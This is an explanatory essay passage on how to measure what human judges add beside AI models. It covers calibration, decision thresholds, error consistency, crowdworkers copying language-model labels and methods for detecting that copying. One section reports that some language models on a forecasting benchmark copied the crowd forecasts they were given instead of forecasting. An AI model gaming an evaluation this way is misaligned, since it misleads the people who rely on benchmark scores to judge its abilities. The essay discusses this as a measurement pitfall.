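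The ResQu score makes more sense where the human has nothing to add. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a dairy where an alert tells an operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right more than 99.9% of the time, while operators estimate that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even if an operator thinks the tank is still full despite the alert, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Wrongly cleaning a full tank costs about 5,000 shekels and needlessly checking an empty one costs 750, so the operator should always obey the alert, which gives a score of 0. When the researchers described a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and other staff outside the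 control room judged him similarly. The ResQu score is a useful defence of the operator in such a case.

A later paper, Douer and Meyer (2023), *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, adds two measures for single past events. The first compares three probability estimates: one from the system's information alone, one from the human's own information alone, and one that combines them correctly. The human's share is:

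distance from combined to system / (distance from combined to system + distance from combined to human)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance from the first section. In the paper's example, the system's alert implies a 72% chance of a real signal, while the human's own observation implies 1%. Together they imply 8%, which is much closer to the human's estimate, so her share is 79%. If the human and the system independently reach the same estimate, each gets a share of 50%, which is fairer to the human than a share of 0.

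The second measure scores how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the human knew. The best available action scores 1, and worse actions score less the lower their expected payoff is. In the example, the human dismissed the alert and the signal turned out to be real, but dismissing it was entirely reasonable because the chance of a signal was only 8%. A coin flipper would often score below 1, since she would choose the worse of two actions about half the time. The exact score of a worse action is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the units of the payoffs. An action that is worse by 1 point scores 0.37, but if all the payoffs are divided by ten, the same action scores 0.90.

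The new measures would solve much of the problem if one could calculate them. They require the probability that the human's own evidence supports, but Douer and Meyer acknowledge that one can usually observe only what people did. An experimenter who draws the rectangles can work out the probability each implies, but a hospital can't easily do this for a doctor's impression of a patient. For repeated decisions, where more data are available, the 2023 paper keeps the original formula, so the coin flipper still scores 1.

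Having people judge the same cases more than once would remove the coin flipper's advantage without requiring data on outcomes. One could subtract from H(Z | Y) the uncertainty that remains about a person's action when they see the same case and recommendation again. The coin flipper's score would fall from 1 to 0. The score of the person who overrides a random tenth of cases would also fall to 0, while the person who overrides only the machine's mistakes would keep her 0.47. Estimating this uncertainty precisely would take many repetitions of each case, but even one repetition would show whether people override the same recommendations again. Someone who consistently overrides the machine for a bad reason, such as the patient's surname, would still score high.

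## How do miscalibration and different decision thresholds create disagreement?

Having a doctor judge the same patients twice shows how much of the gap is noise. The rest is stable, but it may still contain nothing that the model lacks. Suppose a doctor has exactly the same information as the model and ranks the patients in the same order, but avoids extreme numbers. Her log-odds are always half the model's. (The odds are the probability of a bad outcome divided by the probability of a good one, and halving their logarithm means taking their square root.)

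| Model's probability | Model's odds | Doctor's odds | Doctor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Her predictions differ from the model's for every patient except those given a probability of exactly 50%. These differences aren't noise, since she would give the same answers again. But anyone who knows the model's prediction can work out hers, so her predictions add no information.

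The doctor's numbers may be better than the model's. If only 75% of the patients the model puts at 90% do badly, it is overconfident and the doctor is right. The hospital should then prefer her numbers, although it could get the same improvement by taking the square root of the model's odds.

Whether these differences affect the disagreement rate depends on the hospital's threshold for admission. If the hospital admits patients above 50%, the doctor and the model never disagree. If it admits patients above 70%, they disagree about everyone the model puts between 70% and about 84%.

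### Small gaps near 0 and 1

Kullback–Leibler divergence makes some differences of scale look much larger than others. In each row below, the doctor's and the model's predictions differ by nine percentage points.

| Doctor | Model | Squared gap | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 90.9% | 99.9% | 0.0081 | 0.325 |

The divergence depends on the ratios between the doctor's and the model's probabilities. In the first row, the doctor gives a good outcome a 50% chance and the model gives it 41%, a ratio of 1.2. In the last row, the doctor gives it 9.1% and the model gives it 0.1%, a ratio of 91. If the model gave an outcome exactly 100% and the doctor gave it anything less, the divergence would be infinite.

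Ratios are sometimes the right comparison. If the unlikely outcome is a disaster, the difference between 10% and 1% matters a lot. But the divergence is a fragile measure of what the doctor contributes. If the model in the last row gave 99% instead of 99.9%, the divergence would fall from 0.325 to 0.123. A few such cases can also dominate an average. If 95 patients are like the first row and five are like the last, those five account for just over half the total.

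### Recalibrating before comparing

A fairer comparison first puts both judges on the same scale. One collects past cases with known outcomes, learns how each judge's stated probabilities relate to what happened, and uses that relationship to correct their probabilities on new cases. A common version fits a straight line to the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The constant a removes a general tendency to predict too high or too low, and b stretches or compresses the scale. If the model in the first example is calibrated, the doctor's correction has a = 0 and b = 2, which reproduces the model's numbers exactly.

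Another method sorts a judge's past answers into bins and replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin. This can correct miscalibration of any shape, but it needs more data. If a bin has five patients and four did badly, the corrected probability is 80%, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. As when estimating the value of someone's information, the comparison should use cases held out from the correction.

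Recalibration requires outcomes, so it gives up the gap's main advantage, which is that it can be measured without them. Fitting the doctor's log-odds to the model's would remove the difference in scale without using outcomes, but it wouldn't show whose scale was wrong.

Recalibration can miss some errors because they cancel out. Suppose a doctor gives each patient in a group a 40% chance of doing badly, and half the patients are young and half are old. If 60% of the young patients and 20% of the old ones do badly, 40% of the whole group does, so she appears calibrated. A correction based only on her stated probability leaves both errors in place. Recalibration also can't remove noise, although it can shrink a noisy judge's answers towards the average.

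### Calibration and discrimination

A judge can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual patients. If 40% of patients do badly, a judge who gives every patient a 40% risk is calibrated. Suppose a model is also calibrated, but gives half of these patients a 70% risk and the other half 10%. The judge and the model differ by 30 percentage points on every patient, and recalibration won't reduce the difference because both are already calibrated.

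The judge who gives everyone 40% and the model differ in discrimination, the ability to rank cases. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who did badly had a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen one who didn't, with ties counting as half. The judge's AUC is 50% and the model's is 81%. Halving someone's log-odds would leave their AUC unchanged, because it doesn't change the order of the patients.

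Li and Steyvers (2025) explain in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* that one can often correct calibration afterwards, but discrimination is hard to improve without changing the judge. The gap that remains after recalibration may therefore mean that the human knows less than the model.

### Putting human and machine confidence on one scale

Differences in scale also matter when someone combines the two judgements. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents methods for the common case where the model gives probabilities and the human gives only a label. A confusion matrix records how often the human gives each label for each true answer.

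For example, suppose a doctor calls 20% of ill patients healthy and 90% of healthy patients healthy, and that her errors are unrelated to the model's. The model gives a patient a 70% chance of illness, and she says the patient is healthy. Her answer multiplies the odds of illness by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the probability to 34%. Now suppose the model is overconfident and gives 95% to patients who are ill only 70% of the time. The same calculation would give 81%, and the combined answer would be "ill". Calibrating the model first avoids this mistake.

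*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) adds people's confidence to the analysis. In the experiment, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for each category. A "high" rating can't be compared directly with a probability of 93%, so the researchers built a statistical model of how both arise.

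The statistical model assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher. The two sets of scores can be correlated. The network's probabilities give its scores directly. The person's label and confidence rating are noisy evidence of her scores, because she usually picks a category with a high score and tends to be more confident when that score is higher. The researchers estimated these relationships from images with known answers and tested the combined predictions on other images.

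Confidence made a large difference on the most distorted images. Combining a person's label with a network's label gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, adding the network's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. Also correcting for categories that people or networks tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%. On the least distorted images, all three additions raised accuracy only from 89.5% to 93.3%.

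The scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. These correlations are more informative than a raw gap because the statistical model accounts for differences in how people and networks express confidence. They also help explain why mixed pairs did well, since a second opinion is more useful when it is less like the first.

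Steyvers and colleagues counted a result as complementarity if a person and a network together did better than two people and better than two networks. This happened only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the weakest network, was sometimes a less useful partner for a person than another person was. A lower correlation would have widened the range of accuracies at which mixed pairs do best, but even zero correlation wouldn't have removed the limit. The networks are old, so the particular accuracies matter less than the method.

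Li and Steyvers used the same images to study metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a judge's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured it with a version of the AUC and found that a less accurate partner can be the better one if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher.

To apply their formula, suppose a human is right 70% of the time, whatever the AI's confidence, and takes over whenever the AI is less than 70% likely to be right.

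| AI's accuracy | AUC for its own right and wrong answers | Cases the human takes over | AI's accuracy on those cases | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 64% | 81% |
| 70% | 92% | 36% | 31% | 84% |

The second AI makes more mistakes, but it has low confidence in most of them, so the human can take over in those cases. Across pairs of people and networks, the accuracy Li and Steyvers predicted correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy they observed.

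People sometimes use "calibration" to mean discrimination as well. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which applies these ideas to language models, names calibrated confidence and different errors as the two conditions for complementarity. But it explains calibration by saying that accuracy tends to rise with confidence. A judge who is always 20 points too confident could meet that condition, so the condition is closer to discrimination.

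### When people's confidence shifts

Recalibration works only if people keep using the probability scale the same way, and working with an AI may change how they use it. In an experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%.

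In the second round, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each question. Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's, and in the third round it remained closer to the AI's than at the start. Telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. Participants' accuracy didn't measurably change. They were right only about 64% of the time without help, so anyone whose confidence settled near 80% was probably overconfident.

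Everyone worked with the AI in the second round, so practice may explain part of the shift. But if the effect is real, a correction fitted before people work with the AI may be wrong once they do, and the gap between stated probabilities can shrink without anyone learning anything about the cases.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's calibration on the same kind of task. In their first study, with 94 people, those with worse calibration ended up wrong more often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A second study, with 241 people and no AI, tested three remedies. Asking people why they might be wrong and giving them feedback on their confidence both improved calibration, but inviting them to bet on their answers didn't. All three improved accuracy.

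The third study gave some of its 117 participants feedback before they worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who got feedback were better calibrated, more accurate, and less likely to reject correct recommendations. When they and the AI differed in confidence, they also more often followed the more confident of the two. But Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often final decisions agreed with the AI, or in how often participants switched to its answer. Someone who tracked only the override rate could easily have missed the improvement.

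It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better calibration, because the feedback group had also answered 20 extra practice questions and learned the correct answers. Its accuracy was already higher before it saw the AI's advice. Feedback also led this group to make more mistakes than the other group when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right.

### Different thresholds

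Two judges can also agree on every probability and still make different decisions. Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model recommends admission above 0.5, and the doctor admits above 0.3. They disagree about the 20% of patients whose risk is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the doctor admits all of them.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Sending home a patient with risk p has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), while admitting the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a needless admission). Admission is therefore better when:

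p > cost of a needless admission / (cost of a miss + cost of a needless admission)

If a miss and a needless admission are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If their harms are in the ratio 7 to 3, it is 0.3.

For every 100 patients, the doctor admits 20 whom the model would discharge. Their average risk is 40%, so about eight would do badly if discharged. She avoids those eight misses but adds 12 needless admissions, which lowers her accuracy to 71%, compared with the model's 75%. Whether her overrides improve the decisions depends on how the two mistakes should be weighted. If a miss counts as 7 units of loss and a needless admission as 3, her overrides prevent 56 units and add 36, a net gain of 20. If both mistakes count as 5, they prevent 40 and add 60, a net loss of 20.

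The disagreement rate in this example also depends on the patients' risks. The doctor and the model never disagree if every patient's risk is below 0.3, and always disagree if every risk is between 0.3 and 0.5.

A simple check is to lower the model's threshold until it admits as many patients as the doctor, then compare whom each admits. Here the disagreement would disappear. This check doesn't require outcome data, but it removes only a difference that applies equally to all patients. Any remaining disagreement could come from information, noise, or consequences that vary from patient to patient.

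Another solution is to ask for probabilities as well as decisions. A decision shows only which side of the threshold someone's belief was on, and often nobody has told them what the threshold should be. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that people who don't know how researchers will score their decisions may pursue different goals, so researchers can't tell bad judgement from a different understanding of the task. Of the 46 studies of decisions made with AI that they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants in at least one condition enough information to support such conclusions.

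### Disagreement over goals

A doctor who always uses a threshold of 0.3 adds no predictive information, because anyone who knows the model's predicted probability can predict her decision. Tests for private information would rightly find none. But if 0.3 reflects the harm to patients better than 0.5 does, she contributes by correcting the system's goals.

A person can still contribute after she and the model stop disagreeing. If the hospital accepts her view and sets the model's threshold to 0.3, her overrides will stop, but her judgement about how harmful each kind of error is will shape every recommendation.

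The right threshold can differ between patients. Suppose two patients each have a 40% risk. One lives near the hospital with a daughter who can bring him back if he gets worse, and the other lives alone two hours away. Mistakenly sending the second patient home would be more dangerous, so the doctor might reasonably admit only him. Her knowledge of their circumstances helps her judge how harmful a bad outcome would be, but it may not help her predict whether one occurs. Doctors also have duties that no risk estimate can settle. If a patient understands the danger and refuses to stay, the doctor will generally have to let him go.

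But an unusual threshold doesn't always reflect good values. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician described often treating patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". This may be sensible, because untreated pneumonia can be deadly. But the decisions of a doctor who treats too many people mainly to avoid blame for a missed case would look the same. To tell these motives apart, one would have to ask doctors for their reasons and decide which consequences should count.

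### Separating skill from thresholds

Researchers who compare doctors with each other face a similar problem, because a doctor who diagnoses more pneumonia may be more cautious or less able to recognise it. An invented example shows how to separate caution from skill. Three radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays from similar groups of patients, and 100 patients in each group have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | Correct diagnoses | Missed cases |
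|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 150 | 90 | 10 |
| C | 150 | 70 | 30 |

B may simply have a lower threshold than A, since B makes more diagnoses and misses fewer cases. A lower threshold can't explain C's results, because C makes more diagnoses than A and also misses more cases. If A lowered the threshold, A would keep the 80 correct diagnoses and might add to them, so C must be worse than A at telling patients who have the condition from those who don't.

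*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) applied this reasoning to real radiologists. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so differences in diagnosis rates were unlikely to come from the patients. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, the same pattern as C. Skill explained an estimated 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates. According to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), the data covered more than 4 million potential cases, and skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

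These percentages depend on the researchers' statistical assumptions. Chan and colleagues say only that skill and preferences "may be partially identified", meaning that the data rule out some answers but leave more than one possible.

Skill also affects how often someone should make a diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for diagnosing it is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A radiologist who could recognise pneumonia perfectly would diagnose 10% of patients. One who couldn't tell who had it would give every patient a 10% probability, which is above the threshold, and should diagnose them all. The two weigh the errors the same way but disagree about 90% of patients. So even if a human's overrides all go in the same direction, they may reflect less skill at recognising the disease rather than a different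 view of how bad each error is.

The same issue arises with the number of tests doctors order. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* separates a doctor's general tendency to order scans from differences in how much patients would benefit from them. If a doctor orders more scans only because her threshold is lower, the extra scans go to lower-risk patients, and a smaller share of her scans should find anything.

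Judges may have goals that a prediction leaves out. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York bail decisions and considered whether judges departed from an algorithm's risk ranking because they cared about something else, such as violent crime or racial fairness. In one simulation, following the algorithm while jailing the same share of defendants reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. Those two goals are therefore unlikely to explain most of the departures. But the researchers could test only for goals they could measure in the records. If a judge released a mother so she could look after her children, and she then missed her trial, the researchers would count the release as a mistake.

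## How does copying distort the gap?

Noise, miscalibration and unusual thresholds can all widen the gap without adding information. Copying can widen or narrow it, depending on who copied whom. The human may have copied her answers from the reference model (the one we compare her answers with) or from a different model, or the reference model may have copied its answers from people.

### Copying the reference model

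Suppose again that a doctor is right about 80% of patients and the hospital's model about 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of patients. If she then copies the model's answer for a random half of her patients, the disagreement rate falls to 13%. Her measured accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but her answers can now add less to the model's, because the highest accuracy possible from choosing between the two falls from 98% to 94%.

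People probably don't copy at random. A doctor who copies mainly when she is unsure will copy on many of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed with the model, so copying half her answers could remove more than half of the disagreement. We also can't tell how much a doctor copied from the disagreement rate alone, because a doctor who copied nothing but happened to share many of the model's mistakes could also disagree with it 13% of the time.

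Copying also distorts the estimate of noise. If a doctor judges the same charts twice and copies the model both times, she seems perfectly consistent only because the model gave the same answers both times.

Tests for private information handle this case properly. Someone who copies every answer adds nothing to the model's predictions, and ExpertTest would find nothing.

### Copying a different model

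Suppose the doctor pastes each chart into a chatbot and reports its answer. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those of the hospital's model, the disagreement rate is 26%, the same as when she used her own judgement. She could also pass a test for private information if the chatbot uses parts of the chart that the hospital's model ignores, but the hospital could get the same information by running the chatbot itself.

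Two doctors who copy a chatbot's answers will also seem to confirm each other. The table compares them with two doctors who are just as accurate but judge for themselves and make unrelated errors. The figures are for yes-or-no questions and a chatbot that gives both doctors the same answer.

| | Both doctors depart from the model | They are right when they do |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent doctors | 10% of patients | 64% of the time |
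| Two doctors with the same chatbot | 26% of patients | 31% of the time |

When two doctors independently reject the model's answer, the hospital should usually believe them, but if both copied the chatbot's answer, the hospital is counting the chatbot's opinion twice.

### When the model copies people

A model can also learn its answers from people. If a hospital trains a model on its doctors' past decisions, the model will tend to agree with the doctors, and the gap will be small because the doctors influenced the model so much. Someone who used the gap to measure human contribution would conclude that the doctors add little, even though the model would have had nothing to imitate without them.

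One documented case comes from forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark which supplied some of Byun and Wilder's data, tests language models on questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. In some test runs, the models received the crowd's forecasts along with the questions.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that several models copied the market forecasts they were given. (Good Judgment relies on human forecasters, so it has an interest in the matter.) GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. If we counted only exact matches as agreement, the disagreement rate would be 79%, even though the model hardly departed from the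 market forecasts.

A model that receives the crowd's forecasts doesn't necessarily copy them, though. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o was given the crowd's forecasts on market questions with two different prompts. Its mean squared error was 0.069 when prompted to reason in steps and 0.146 when prompted to answer immediately, so it can't have copied the forecasts closely both times.

Models can pick up human forecasts without being given them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that market forecasts may be in a model's training data or appear in its news searches. A model that finds the right market can match the crowd without any forecasting ability, which makes comparing the two circular.

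The paper proposes measuring how much better than the crowd a model does, and then letting the model see the market price. ForecastBench has moved in this direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models in the benchmark's "Tournament" category receive the current market forecast, while "Baseline" models don't. *The copier line*, a forum post that analyses the benchmark's code, explains that the tournament ranking uses the squared error of the market price to measure how hard each market question is. A model that copies the price therefore scores exactly the same as the market.

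One could score people in the same way. If a hospital scored a doctor by how much her answers improved on the model's, she would gain nothing by copying that model. But the hospital would need to know the outcomes, and she could still score well by copying a better model.

The gap is the same whether the human copied the model or the model copied the human. To tell which happened, one needs to know what information each had access to, and when.

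### Agreement beyond chance

An obvious way to look for copying is to check whether two judges agree more often than they would by chance. Jacob Cohen proposed the standard measure, kappa, in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the judges would agree if their answers were unrelated, given how often each judge gives each answer. For example, if a doctor and a model each admit 90% of patients, they would agree on 82% of patients by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they always agree, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

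Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied κ to whether each answer is right or wrong, rather than to the answers themselves. They call the result error consistency. Two judges now "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For yes-or-no questions, error consistency is the disagreement rate in another form:

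error consistency = 1 − (disagreement rate / disagreement rate expected from unrelated errors)

Error consistency solves one of the problems with the plain disagreement rate. Someone who flips a coin disagrees with the model half the time, but we would expect that from her accuracy alone, so her error consistency with the model is 0. However, error consistency can't be calculated without outcomes. It also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If a doctor and a model give two different wrong diagnoses, they count as consistent.

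Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. People agreed well beyond chance about which images were hard, and the networks agreed with each other even more, whatever their design. But agreement between people and networks was close to chance for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. All the networks were trained on the same collection of images. If chatbots trained on similar text also behave alike, two doctors who consult different chatbots may still repeat the same mistakes.

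### How accuracy limits the range

The judges' accuracies limit how high or low error consistency can go. If a human is right 80% of the time and a model 90%, they disagree least when the human makes all of the model's mistakes, which gives an error consistency of 0.62. They disagree most when they have no mistakes in common, which gives −0.15.

| Human's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Lowest possible error consistency | Highest possible error consistency |
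|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1 | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 90% | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Error consistency can reach 1 only if both judges are equally accurate. It is 0 if only one judge is always right, and undefined if both are, because the formula then becomes zero divided by zero.

This makes it risky to rank people by their error consistency with a model. A doctor who is right 60% of the time can't score above 0.29 with the 90% model, even if she makes every one of its mistakes. A doctor who is right 80% of the time could score 0.4 while sharing only some of the model's mistakes, so the less accurate doctor would look more independent.

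### The copy model

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, gave κ a more concrete meaning. In their copy model, one judge answers each question, and a second judge copies that answer with probability c. Otherwise the second judge answers at random, in proportion to how often she gives each answer. If the two judges give each answer equally often, then:

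observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × expected agreement

Putting this into Cohen's formula gives κ = c, the probability of copying. For the doctor and the model who each admit 90% of patients and agree on 91% of cases, κ is 0.5. Under the copy model, this would mean that the doctor copied half of her answers.

If the judges' answer frequencies differ, a correction factor applies:

κ = c × (1 − Σ P₁(y)²) / (1 − Σ P₁(y)P₂(y))

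P₁(y) is how often the first judge gives answer y, and P₂(y) is how often the copier does, including the answers she copied. The formula also works for error consistency, with "right" and "wrong" as the two possible answers.

The doctor who copied the model for half of her patients ended up right 85% of the time, while the model was right 90% of the time. The factor is 0.18/0.22, or 0.82, and multiplying it by the half she copied gives an error consistency of 0.41. Reading this number directly as the share of copied answers would therefore understate the true share of 0.5.

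To apply the correction, we also have to decide who copied whom. If the model had copied the doctor, the factor would be 1.16, and the same error consistency of 0.41 would mean that it had copied 35% of her answers.

For error consistency, the factor is exactly 1 if the copied judge is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing networks with people use images that people get right half the time, but a hospital can't choose its patients this way.

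### Sampling error

Estimates of error consistency are also imprecise, because they depend on the few cases where the person or the model was wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right about 95 of the same 100 patients. Error consistency is 0.37 if two of the five mistakes each makes are on the same patients, and 0.58 if three are. Under the copy model, that one patient would raise the estimated share of answers the doctor copied from about a third to more than half.

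Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in error consistency by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, or from simulated data, and recalculating it. Even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so 100 cases would give an interval about 0.4 wide, and an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with values from about 0.3 to 0.7. Estimates also tend to be too low when there are few cases and the judges are nearly always right, because in some samples one judge makes no mistakes and error consistency drops to 0.

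They then re-examined a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition networks with people. Its main conclusion, that people were more consistent with each other than with the networks, still held. But the differences between networks mostly did not hold up, because each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They got a similar result for Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how closely they behave like people. Any of its top ten networks could have been the second best.

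They advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each judge and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%. A doctor who reviews a few cases a day would take a long time to reach 1,000.

### Agreement without copying

The main problem is that people can agree far more than chance predicts without copying anything, and more data would not solve it. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people identified objects from black silhouettes. The participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and truck. On average they were right 72% of the time.

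The ten people form 45 pairs, and the average error consistency of a pair was 0.489. A much better explanation for this than copying is that some silhouettes are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Under the copy model, this figure would mean that people copied roughly half of their answers from each other, but the experiment gave them little opportunity to do so.

This effect can be strong. Suppose everyone has a 95% chance of being right on each easy image and a 30% chance on each hard one, and 70% of the images are easy and 30% are hard. Two people who work alone, and whose mistakes on any given image are unrelated, will each be right 75.5% of the time. At that accuracy, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 63% of images by chance. They will actually be both right or both wrong on about 81%, which gives an error consistency of 0.48.

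Athreya and Malladi show that error consistency is a rescaled covariance, which makes the role of difficulty easier to see:

error consistency = 2 × (covariance of model's correctness and share of people who are right) / (1 − expected agreement)

The covariance is positive whenever the model tends to do better on images that more people get right. The formula has no term for the cause of that agreement.

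People and models can also share difficulties. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 students classify distorted images on a screen in a dark laboratory room and compared their answers with those of 58 vision models. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Taken literally and without the correction factor, the copy model would imply that the most consistent pair shared about 40% of its answers through copying, even though the students were not copying from a model.

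In the silhouette test, four recent commercial models were more accurate than the average person and at least as consistent with the group of ten people as the people were with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency. The models received only the image and a list of categories. The ten people's answers have been public for years, so they could have been in a model's training data, but a simpler explanation for the consistency is that the same images are hard for both people and models.

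This means that the baseline for detecting copying should be the agreement between people who had no chance to copy, rather than 0. If doctors who work without a model have an average error consistency of 0.5, a value of 0.5 between a doctor and a colleague does not suggest copying. But even this baseline is loose. Individual pairs in the silhouette experiment ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a pair at 0.8 might make similar errors without any copying.

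Mistakes that people rarely make on their own would be stronger evidence of copying. Suppose a model confuses two drugs with similar names, a mistake almost no unaided doctor makes. If a doctor repeats that mistake and several others like it, shared difficulty is a poor explanation. Error consistency would miss most of this evidence because it records only that both answers were wrong.

### How common is undisclosed use?

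People who collect human judgements online have good reason to worry about copying. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to cheat when summarising texts. The original study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, estimated 33% to 46%. It had only 44 workers and inferred language model use from their keystrokes and the style of their text.

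*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up in the same year, estimated the rate of language model use at about 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate.

Survey answers have the same problem. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. Others may have used them without admitting it.

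These rates are a weak guide to current practice because language models have improved a great deal since the first studies. The rates also all come from tasks with written answers, where a language model saves the most effort. The rate could be quite different when people only choose a label, and copying is harder to detect there because a click has no writing style.

### Looking for agreement that a model can't explain

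Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect copied labels without knowing the right answers. It builds on peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers match those of other workers. Ordinary peer prediction fails if many workers copy the same language model, because their answers match almost perfectly. The conditioned correlated-agreement mechanism instead tests whether workers agree with each other more than a language model's labels would predict.

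It works like this:

1. The person who wants the labels (the requester) has a language model label the questions, or a sample of them.
2. She sorts the questions into groups by the language model's label.
3. For each question that a worker answered, she picks a random peer who answered it too. The worker gets a point if their two answers agree.
4. She picks another question at random from those the peer answered in the same group. The worker loses a point if her answer to the first question agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
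5. She averages the points within each group, then averages across the groups, giving more weight to labels that the language model uses more often.

For yes-or-no questions, two answers agree if they are the same. With more options, the method learns from the data which pairs of answers count as agreeing. Within a group, a pair counts as agreeing if the two answers occur on the same question more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

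Subtracting agreement on different questions makes copying worthless. Suppose a language model labels a group of comments "not toxic", but 20% of them are toxic in a way people tend to notice, such as sarcasm. A careful worker flags 80% of the toxic comments and 5% of the others, and careful workers make unrelated mistakes. A copier always gives the model's label.

| Pair | Agree on the same comment | Agree on different comments | Score |
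|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 86% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Careful worker and copier | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Two copiers always agree, but they would agree just as often if each labeled a different comment from this group, so they score 0. Someone who answers at random also scores 0 on average. Careful workers tend to flag the same comments, which the language model's label can't explain.

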